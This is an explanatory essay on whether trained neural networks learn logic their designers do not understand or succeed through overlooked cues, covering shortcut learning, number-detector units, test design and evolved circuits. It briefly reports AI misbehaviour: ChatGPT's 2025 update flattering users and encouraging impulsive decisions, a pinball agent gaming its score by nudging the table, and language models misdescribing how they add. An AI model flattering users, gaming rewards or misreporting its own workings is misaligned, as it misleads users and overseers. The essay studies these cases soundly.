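# Can a learned system outrun its designers' understanding? Emergent logic, overlooked causes and algorithms too complex to summarise

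## What do engineers know about a system that learns?

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing down the steps that lead from an input to an answer. Engineers write a short program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system gives the right answers on a collection of examples. The adjusted numbers then determine how the system answers other inputs. Systems made this way recognise faces, play chess and write prose, and some have done better than their makers expected. One possible explanation is that training produced a general procedure that nobody designed. Another is engineer oversight, meaning that the engineers overlooked something obvious in the data, the test or the task. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what engineers do and do not know about a trained system, and a very small system is enough to show most of this.

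### A network that adds

Suppose an engineer wants a program that adds two numbers, but sets up a neural network instead of writing the addition herself. A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and sums the results. The smallest version has one unit and two weights, and for inputs a and b its output is w₁a + w₂b. The weights start at arbitrary values, say 0.5 and 0.2. For the inputs 3 and 4, the network outputs 2.3, but the right answer is 7.

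Training corrects such errors over many examples. It needs a measure of how wrong the network is, which engineers call the loss. A common choice is the square of the gap between the output and the right answer, here 4.7 squared, or about 22.1. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step of ordinary size takes the two weights to 0.782 and 0.576. The output rises to 4.65 and the loss falls to about 5.5. After many such steps on many different pairs, both weights settle at 1, and anyone can see from them what the network does.

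It is easy to read because the engineer chose a structure that can compute only weighted sums, and she knew beforehand that a weighted sum was the answer. Nobody knows a formula of that kind for translating a sentence. Practical networks therefore have many units in layers, and a unit in the middle typically passes on its sum only if the sum is positive, which lets the network compute things no weighted sum can. An adding network of this form, with 100 input switches for each of two numbers between 0 and 99, 128 units in the middle and one output for each of the 199 possible totals, has 51,072 weights. The same training method applies, with a loss suited to picking one answer out of 199, but the result is a list of decimals, none of which means "add" by itself.

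The engineer trains the network on 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs of inputs and keeps the other 7,000 as a test. Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that had only stored its 3,000 examples would have no basis for answering the rest, so a high test score is evidence of something more than storage. Some correct answers could still come from storage, however, because 73 + 37 has the same answer as 37 + 73, and about three in ten of the held-back pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. A network that stored pairs and ignored their order would get those right without adding anything, and an engineer who overlooked this might well mistake the result for the first signs of arithmetic.

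### The procedure engineers write and the algorithm they do not

In discussions of such systems, "the algorithm" can mean two things. The training procedure is the short program that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The engineer wrote it and can explain every line. The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained weights carry out, for example when the network adds 73 and 37, and no engineer wrote it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction in an explainer on emergence, saying that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it should produce the result. The software writer SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, likens the training procedure to a search. The engineer knows the problem and knows that the search found some solution, but may have very little idea what the solution is.

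Engineers can know the training procedure and the task without knowing which solution a network will learn. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives the example of modular addition in the episode *AI Safety Regulations*. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on it can memorise the answers or learn one of several algorithms that all work, depending on the starting conditions.

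The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the standard vocabulary for this gap in 1982. *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure* (French and Thomas, 2015) summarises his scheme as three levels for describing anything that processes information. The computational level is the goal, such as producing the sum of two numbers. The representational or algorithmic level is the method. One could add column by column and carry, look up the answer in a printed table, or turn a dial by the first number and then by the second. The implementational level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or a chip performing multiplications.

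For the adding network, the engineer chose the goal and can state it exactly. She can also read every weight to its last decimal and record every intermediate value as the network runs. She does not know the method by which the weights achieve the goal. (Strictly, she knows the goal only as what she asked for. The loss checks the network on the training examples, and a network can agree with addition there and compute something else elsewhere.) French and Thomas complain of the same gap in the 1980s neural-network models of human cognition. In their view, reporting that "changes in the weights between nodes in the network produced the outcome" does not explain the outcome, because it leaves out the organisation at the levels between the weights and the outcome.

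The missing level matters in practice because an engineer needs to know which method the network uses to predict where it will fail. A lookup table fails on every pair outside it. Column addition, once it works, works for numbers of any length. A dial with coarse markings gives answers that are close but slightly wrong. All three could score well on the same easy test. Even when a system can talk, asking it how it works is not a reliable way to find out. Gyges reports that, on the best current account, large language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of text) add by placing numbers on a circle or helix and rotating. A model asked how it got its answer describes carrying the digits.

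### Four grades of understanding

Understanding a system can mean at least four things: knowing how it was made, predicting its output, explaining the mechanism that produces that output, and changing it reliably. Someone who understands a bicycle in one of these ways usually understands it in the others, but engineers can understand a trained network in some of these ways and not the rest. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an example from late 2024.

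Language models of the time tended to answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was the bigger number. Their makers had written the training code and gathered the data, so they had the first grade of understanding in full. They did not learn of the error that way; people found it by asking the question. Once the error was known, anybody could predict the wrong answer to that question without knowing the cause. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, then looked for the cause in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, a unit in the network that produces a number as it runs, they had collected the kinds of text that drove that number highest and trained a second model to summarise the results in English. Some of the most active neurons while the model produced its answer were ones previously associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a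 calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

That last step is an intervention, a change made inside a network to test whether a part does what an explanation claims. It is good evidence that the dates and verses contributed to the mistake, but it doesn't show how the network compares two decimals when it gets the answer right. The researchers changed the output while understanding only a fragment of the mechanism. One corrected answer also doesn't show that the change is reliable, which would require the network to still answer questions about real dates correctly. Yudkowsky, who applauded the demonstration, adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line hand-written program.

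People can also change a system without being able to predict how it will behave. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, tests before release did not reveal the problem, and OpenAI learned of it from users. Goodfire works on interpretability and so has an interest in the lesson drawn from this episode, but the sequence of events is clear. How well developers can predict a model also depends on what they measure. CSET notes that a language model's overall loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers enlarge the model, while its score on a single task such as three-digit addition has been much harder to predict.

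### Is it true that nobody understands these systems?

Advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, meaning that nobody can see how they reach their conclusions. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent progress had "resolved this issue". If Anyone Builds It reproduces the passage and names the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, among the co-signatories. The firm later made the same claim to the British Parliament in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee. That evidence was largely a case for open-source models, and solving the black-box problem would have removed one argument for restricting them.

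Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Carmack said that he had not proofread what he signed and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not much care about the issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it was untrue. These remarks are reported in If Anyone Builds It, which is unsympathetic to the firm. Casado sounds less contrite in his conversation with Labenz, where he says of large models that "we can map them to formal systems and we know how they work". He is referring to results that treat a language model's basic operation as a kind of averaging over its data, and its use of examples in a prompt as statistical updating on evidence. If these results hold, they limit what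 a model can do, but they do not reveal the logic behind particular conclusions, which the firm had declared transparent. For example, they do not show which of several methods of addition a particular network uses.

The heads of the leading laboratories contradict the letter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own creations work. When a model summarises a financial document, he says, nobody can tell precisely why it chose one word over another. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar admission in 2024 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in 2025. Amodei has something to gain, since he says Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage. But this is an odd thing for a manufacturer to advertise, and researchers with no product to sell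 say much the same. Amodei probably exaggerates when he calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Gyges points out that people use many medicines whose molecular action nobody knows in detail, and Amodei himself lists economies and snowflakes among the things we understand in principle but not in their particulars.

Some scientists also reject the admission. CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a rebuttal of the computer scientist Matt Welsh's claim that nobody understands large models. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, go further and call such talk mystification that helps to sell the product. They argue that we know the structure of these networks because we designed and built them, and that we also know what they are for and what mathematical function we want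 them to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases also behave in ways we cannot predict, yet no one concludes that experts don't understand them.

Each item on their list is correct, and each belongs to the top or bottom level of Marr's scheme. Their argument fails at the comparison with a database. An engineer can trace a baffling database result through the query and the design because a person wrote the algorithm, which is Marr's middle level. Engineers did not write that level of a trained network, and researchers have recovered pieces of it from large models only by careful investigation. Guest and colleagues have a stronger case about the word. "Nobody understands neural networks" is false of how engineers make them, and a poor basis for hinting that something uncanny is going on inside, but it is close to true of the algorithms that large models learn.

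### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, and that it was a fallacy to suppose that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour.

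By 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features of the board, and adjusted the weights by playing against itself. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could play a better game than the person who wrote it. He could still see what it had learned, because he had chosen the features himself and could read the weight given to each. When the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines might transcend the limitations of their designers, Samuel published a refutation, insisting that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

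## When a system does better than expected, what could explain it?

Even if Samuel was right, engineers put more into a machine than they notice. They supply a training procedure, a large collection of examples and a test, and they seldom examine all three in full. When a trained system does better than they expected, they have two main explanations to consider.

One explanation is that training produced higher-level logic, meaning a learned algorithm that uses the general structure of the task and so works beyond the training examples. If the adding network has learned to add, it should do about as well on new pairs as on its training pairs, even when the reversed version of a new pair was also absent from training. The other explanation is engineer oversight. If an overlooked fact made the result easy, the score should fall once somebody removes that fact, and a crude program that exploits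 only that fact should score nearly as well as the network.

Engineer oversight also requires that a competent person could have found the fact beforehand. Every success has some cause that the engineers did not foresee in detail, so without this condition the explanation would fit any result.

### What engineers can overlook

The overlooked fact may be a cue in the data. If every pair in the engineer's collection happened to be two equal numbers, a network could get every sum right by doubling the first number and ignoring the second. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it gives right answers on the training and test data but is not what the engineers meant to measure. The training data may also contain test items, either as exact copies or slightly altered, like the reversed pairs in the adding example.

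Sometimes the scoring program is faulty. One that compared only the last digit would accept 10 as the answer to 73 + 37. In other cases the scores are correct, but the engineers compare them with too weak a baseline. The adding network has 199 possible answers, so random guessing is right about 0.5% of the time. A program that always answers 99 is right 1% of the time, because 100 of the 10,000 pairs have that total. A network that scores twice as well as random guessing may therefore have learned only the most common answer.

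Finally, a side effect of the software or hardware can supply the answer. The program that prepares the examples might leave the correct total in a part of memory that the network reads as input. Engineers have made all of these mistakes with real systems.

### Both, or neither

A system can do better than expected both because it learned higher-level logic and because its engineers overlooked something. Suppose an engineer wants a network to count white dots in pictures, but all her dots are the same size, so the total white area reveals the number. The network might learn to measure white area correctly in any picture, which is a general procedure applied to a cue she missed. Engineers can also overlook the general rule itself. If a task that looks hard has a simple rule behind it, a network that learns the rule has acquired higher-level logic, and the engineers have still missed something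 obvious.

It is also possible that neither explanation is right and the high score is due to chance. Suppose a team trains 50 networks and gives each a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. A network that guesses has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right. If all 50 are guessing, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will score that high. If the team reports only its best run, that score will look like evidence of ability. Testing that network again on new questions usually reveals the mistake.

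How surprising a result is doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because surprise depends on what the observer expected. An engineer who knew about the reversed pairs would think nothing of a 30% score on the adding test, while a colleague who didn't might call the same score a breakthrough. Surprise is a good reason to investigate, but the evidence has to come from tests for which the two explanations predict different results.

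### How much a test should change one's mind

An example shows how such evidence adds up. For the arithmetic to work, the explanations must exclude each other, so "oversight" here means that the network relies on something the engineer missed and has no general procedure for the task. Suppose she starts out thinking oversight is four times as probable as higher-level logic. Her odds for higher-level logic are then 1:4, a probability of 20%.

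She then designs a test. Before running it, she estimates that a network with higher-level logic would pass with probability 0.7, and a network relying on an oversight with probability 0.1. She uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, to update her odds. If the network passes, she multiplies her odds in favour of higher-level logic by 0.7/0.1, or 7, which raises them from 1:4 to 7:4, or 64%. If it fails, she multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third, which lowers them to 1:12, or about 8%.

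Suppose the network passes, and she runs a second test with pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4, so another pass raises the odds from 7:4 to 28:4, or 7:1, which is a probability of 87.5%. The numbers are illustrative, but in this example two good tests are enough to make a sceptic fairly confident.

This second step assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that under either explanation, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other. This assumption often fails. The engineer's 0.1 was an average over all the things she might have overlooked. A network that relies on an oversight and has passed once is probably relying on a cue that this sort of test leaves in place, so it will probably pass another test of the same sort. If its chance of passing again is 0.8, the same as under higher-level logic, the ratio is 1 and the second pass adds nothing to the 64%.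 If the chance is 0.5, the odds rise only to 2.8:1, or 74%. Ten similar tests can provide little more evidence than one, so it is better to vary them.

The calculation also assumes that one of two explanations is correct. If the network was instead the luckiest of 50, the 87.5% figure doesn't apply.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to change something in the input that should not matter and keep what should. For example, an engineer can make the dots in a picture larger without adding any. If the network's answer changes, it was relying at least partly on size. If the answer stays the same, she has ruled out size but no other cue, and she can only test the cues she thinks of.

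Testing on a new distribution, meaning inputs from a different source or range, can catch cues that nobody thought of. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network to name the number of items in a picture, with 16 possible answers between 1 and 30. It was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures made the same way as the training pictures. When they made the sizes of the items vary 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2%, though it stayed high for numbers up to four. Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found that even the strongest image models they tested failed to tell quantities apart when test conditions differed from training conditions.

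A network whose accuracy drops in this way may still have learned something general. Guessing among 16 answers would be right about 6% of the time, so 64.2% is far above chance and suggests a method that works over a limited range. Conversely, a network that does well on a new distribution may be using a cue that the old and new inputs share.

The easiest test is often to compare the system with a simple baseline, either the crudest program that might do the job or the same network before training. If the baseline scores as well, the result is no longer evidence for anything more elaborate. The trained network may still use a different method, since two different procedures can get the same score. If the crude program fails, another simple program might still succeed.

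Searching the training data can show that test items were in it. To find out whether this affected the network's scores, engineers must compare its scores on those items with its scores on comparable items that were not in the data. A search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of overlap it could detect. A search for exact copies, for example, would miss every reversed pair.

Some methods examine only a network's inputs and outputs, or what went into making it. An intervention, such as silencing some units, can show that a part inside the network contributes to the result, provided that silencing the same number of randomly chosen units does less damage. If the intervention has no effect, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may do the same work. Even if it has an effect, it doesn't show whether the part responds to what the engineer intended or to a cue that occurs alongside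 it.

### A disputed case: number sense in an image network

Researchers have applied most of these tests to the claim that a neural network can develop number detectors without being trained on number. Newborn infants and many animals can judge roughly how many things they see without counting, an ability psychologists call number sense. Some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a particular number of items. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported units that behave the same way in a network trained only to recognise objects.

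They trained the network on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories for its most prominent object. None of the labels included a number. The network named the object correctly in 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers then removed the part that names objects and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures, each containing between one and thirty items.

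The pictures came in three styles. In one, all the dots were about the same size. In another, total dot area and average spacing stayed constant, so pictures with more dots had smaller ones. In the third, the items had various shapes, and for numbers above four the outline around the whole group stayed the same. A unit counted as number-selective if its response changed significantly with the number of items but not with the style. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this test. Each responded most to one number and less and less to numbers further from it, much as the monkey neurons do.

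To test whether these responses were good enough for a task, Nasr and colleagues fed them into a small second network and trained it to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, against 50% for guessing. Like people, it made more mistakes when the two numbers were close together and when both were large. The second network, which gave the answers, learned from examples of matching and non-matching pairs. Scientific American's *An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small* described the ability as appearing "without any training", which is true only in the sense that nobody trained the image network on number.

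In the same article, Peter Gordon, who works on neuroscience and education at Columbia University, objected that such networks respond to "low-level visual information, like lines and angles and shading". He argued that pictures of ten dots merely look more like one another than like pictures of eight, and that the network is "not really picking up number". The three styles of picture were meant to test for a missed cue of this kind. Total area rises with number in one style and stays constant in another, so a unit that tracked only area would respond differently to the two and fail the criterion. The styles control for density and outline in the same way, but they can't rule out a cue that rises with number in all three.

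Fourier power, a measure of the total contrast in a picture, is a candidate for such a cue. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* examined this measure, which closely follows the number of items over a wide range of sizes and spacings. In earlier network studies, some units' responses simply rose with number, and Fourier power predicted those responses better than number did. This partly supports Gordon. However, in the network of Nasr and colleagues, only 0.5% of final-layer units had responses that rose or fell steadily with number, and when the researchers removed units of this kind from the last three layers, matching accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%.

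It's also unclear how much Gordon's point counts against the network in particular. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) explains that psychologists disagree about whether people perceive number itself or estimate it from quantities such as area and density. If people estimate number this way, a network that does the same matches them in this respect.

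### The network before training

A simple baseline weakened the claim more than Gordon's objection did. Zhang and Wu gave the same network design random weights and repeated the analysis without training it. They found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective, more than the 9.6% in the trained network. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean research university, published a fuller study of untrained networks. The group's earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), describes one way to make such a network by shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer. This keeps the weights' values but destroys the arrangement that training gave them.

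According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), these units' responses were enough to compare numbers even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer. The units also showed the animal-like response pattern that had made the 2019 result so striking. The group traced their responses to units in earlier layers whose responses only rise or only fall as dots are added. Random connections combine these earlier responses, and some of the combinations peak at a number in between.

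In the terms of the worked example, finding number-selective units has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The units turn up whether or not training has built anything, so their presence in the trained network is hardly any evidence that training built them. Testing an untrained copy was something a competent person could have done beforehand, so this part of the story is engineer oversight in the form of a weak baseline. (The researchers in question were neuroscientists, but the mistake is the same.)

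That doesn't make the number units an illusion. Kim and colleagues concluded that number sense can arise from a network's layout alone. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* traces it to two familiar operations in a simple network. Filters respond to spots that differ from their surroundings, and the network divides each response by the activity of neighbouring filters. If this is right, the designers overlooked a fairly general rule that they had built into the network without meaning to.

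Zhang and Wu argued that the selective units were an artefact of using too few pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven for each combination of number and style. The share of selective units in the object-trained network fell to about 2% with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. Zhang and Wu concluded that the network has no number sense, but the result doesn't quite support this. A unit counts as selective only if style has no detectable effect on it, and small effects are hard to detect with few pictures. With many pictures, even a slight sensitivity to dot size disqualifies a unit that responds strongly to number.

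When they varied the item sizes more widely and used 100 pictures per combination, the selective units in their own number-trained network vanished too, although the network still named the right number 64.2% of the time. Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found the same mismatch with pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. A network trained on object recognition had 147 selective units out of 37,632, most of them selective for the number one, and was poor at judging number. A network trained on number did far better with only 19 selective units. The number of selective units is evidently a bad guide to what a network can do.

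Interventions support the same conclusion. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, took a different object-trained network and taught it to name numbers of dots from one to nine with 99.6% accuracy. They then silenced the final-layer units that had been number-selective from the start and had kept their preferred number. This did not hurt performance, but silencing all the other units in that layer instead reduced it sharply. Truong et al. (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the less useful units from image networks and also found that the number detectors were not critical to how the networks represent number. Neither experiment tests the original network on its original task, but together they make it doubtful that these units deserve the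 attention they received.

Training on photographs may still improve something that a count of selective units doesn't measure. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained and an untrained version of AlexNet, a standard image network. When the task was to choose the picture with more dots, the two scored almost the same, 85.4% and 84.5%. The researchers then used pictures of mixed black and white dots, and trained a simple classifier on each network's responses to choose the picture with the larger proportion of white. In the hard cases, where that picture had fewer white dots, the untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than chance, and the trained one scored 60.6%.

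| Measure in Cho and colleagues' comparison | Untrained network | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Choosing the picture with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Choosing the larger proportion of white when the count of white dots conflicts | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the gain to the way training separates number and proportion inside the network. In an untrained network, the patterns of activity that vary with number and with proportion overlap heavily. Training pulled them apart in all twelve network designs they tried. To test this explanation, they altered the activity of trained networks so that the patterns for different pictures overlapped more, and number and proportion became harder to read from it. This is better evidence than the 2019 units that training on objects contributes something general, although 60.6% is a modest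 score for a choice between two pictures.

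## How often had the engineers missed something obvious?

More than a century before the dispute about number sense in networks, psychologists had a similar one about a horse. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions, including sums, by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran trials in which he changed one condition at a time, and found that Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view.

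People who knew the answer gave it away with slight movements of the face and head when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped when he saw them. Von Osten had no idea he was doing this, so he was not a fraud. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the same problem in machine learning, researchers now use "Clever Hans" for any system that relies on a shortcut.

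### Source tags and hospitals

Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), traced this pattern across several fields of machine learning and explained in general terms why it arises. Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even one that has little to do with the task. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises this line of research as finding that networks tend to learn an easy feature, such as a background, when it is enough to get the answers right. An ordinary test rarely catches this, because its examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples.

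Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. They studied two classifiers with excellent scores, a neural network and an older type called a Fisher-vector model. For each photograph, they divided the classifier's output score among the pixels to see which had contributed most. When the neural network recognised a horse, these pixels were on the horse and rider, but for the Fisher-vector model they were often in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source.

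About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Nobody had noticed, since people seldom look through thousands of pictures one by one. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's output switched from "car" to "horse". The tag can't explain all of the model's success, because most horse photographs didn't have one. A further analysis found that the model also used the horse and its rider, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles.

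The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others at the edges, and in photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding as its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes, and changing the style of padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers had looked through the network's results for all 20 categories by eye without spotting the problem, and found it only when a program sorted the results into groups. The same approach sometimes showed that a network had learned a sensible strategy. One that played the video game Breakout had learned to dig tunnels at the corners of the wall, as good human players do. But another got superhuman scores at pinball by repeatedly nudging the table, which the simulation allowed but a real machine would have penalised.

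Shortcuts matter more in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They scored each network by how often it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. One network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana.

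The reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Where an X-ray came from was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a separate network trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. Ranking patients only by hospital system scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues tried this baseline only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

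They also tested the explanation directly by choosing training patients so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the advantage over Indiana disappeared. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score rose on new patients from those two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

The network had a moderate ability to detect pneumonia, though the hospital shortcut inflated its score. On patients from one source alone, where recognising the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The Indiana score is therefore about what one would expect from a network that had lost its main shortcut but kept that moderate ability. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, however, so the true figure could easily be 0.75 or 0.88.

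### The tank story

The best-known example of a network learning a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. It gets every photograph right, including those the researchers had held back as a test, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others all on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

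The pseudonymous essayist Gwern spent years looking for the story's source and describes the search in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions contradict one another on almost every point. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the work takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War. In some versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in one the difference comes from how a laboratory developed the film. The earliest printed version Gwern found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research. They called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book the same year.

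The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had said at the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Gwern suspects that the talk was about a tank recogniser for aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built in the early 1960s. Their group was already removing differences in overall brightness from its images, and Kanal later recalled that the system worked well. The Army classified the final reports, so there was little public evidence to contradict the rumour.

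Fredkin had proposed a reasonable hypothesis, and people who retold the story turned it into a result. In a similar story, a network distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. That network existed, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. A claim that engineers overlooked something needs evidence just as much as a claim of higher-level logic does, and people easily believe neat stories about foolish engineers without any.

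### Circuits that used whatever was there

Some stranger cases come from electronics, where the evidence is good. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. He limited the search to a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The ideal output was 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

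Telling the tones apart would be easy with a clock or with components that measure time, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search modelled on natural selection. The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by how far its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The computer carried the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering earlier strings, favouring those that had scored well.

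None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the only remaining fault was some rapid flickering during one of the tones, and from about generation 4,100 the behaviour looked perfect. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed cells at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged performance. Thompson thought these cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The chip's makers had designed the cells to be either on or off. The scoring did not require this, and the search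 found a circuit that used them as components with continuously varying voltages.

The circuit also worked at frequencies other than the two tones used in the search. Its output stayed steady at 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 for those below 1.6 kilohertz. It was reliable over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the search, but it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance there.

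*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell at first rewarded any strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

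Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. They were in effect radios, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which they then amplified. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement, which was long enough to earn a good score.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

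Thompson's circuit is hard to assign to a single explanation. He didn't foresee that unconnected cells would matter, but he had deliberately left the search free to use the physics of the chip, so this was hardly carelessness. He also couldn't have worked out the circuit beforehand, since he says that designing it on paper would mean calculating the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon. The search produced a procedure that nobody had designed and that worked on new tones. If this counts as higher-level logic, it is a fragile kind that also depended on a particular chip at a moderate temperature.

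The radio is closer to plain oversight. Layzell knew that his scoring rule rewarded noise, and a competent person could have predicted that some circuits would earn points without oscillating. Nobody would have predicted a radio, but it didn't solve the problem of building an oscillator, because the circuit only passed on a signal that other machines were producing.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

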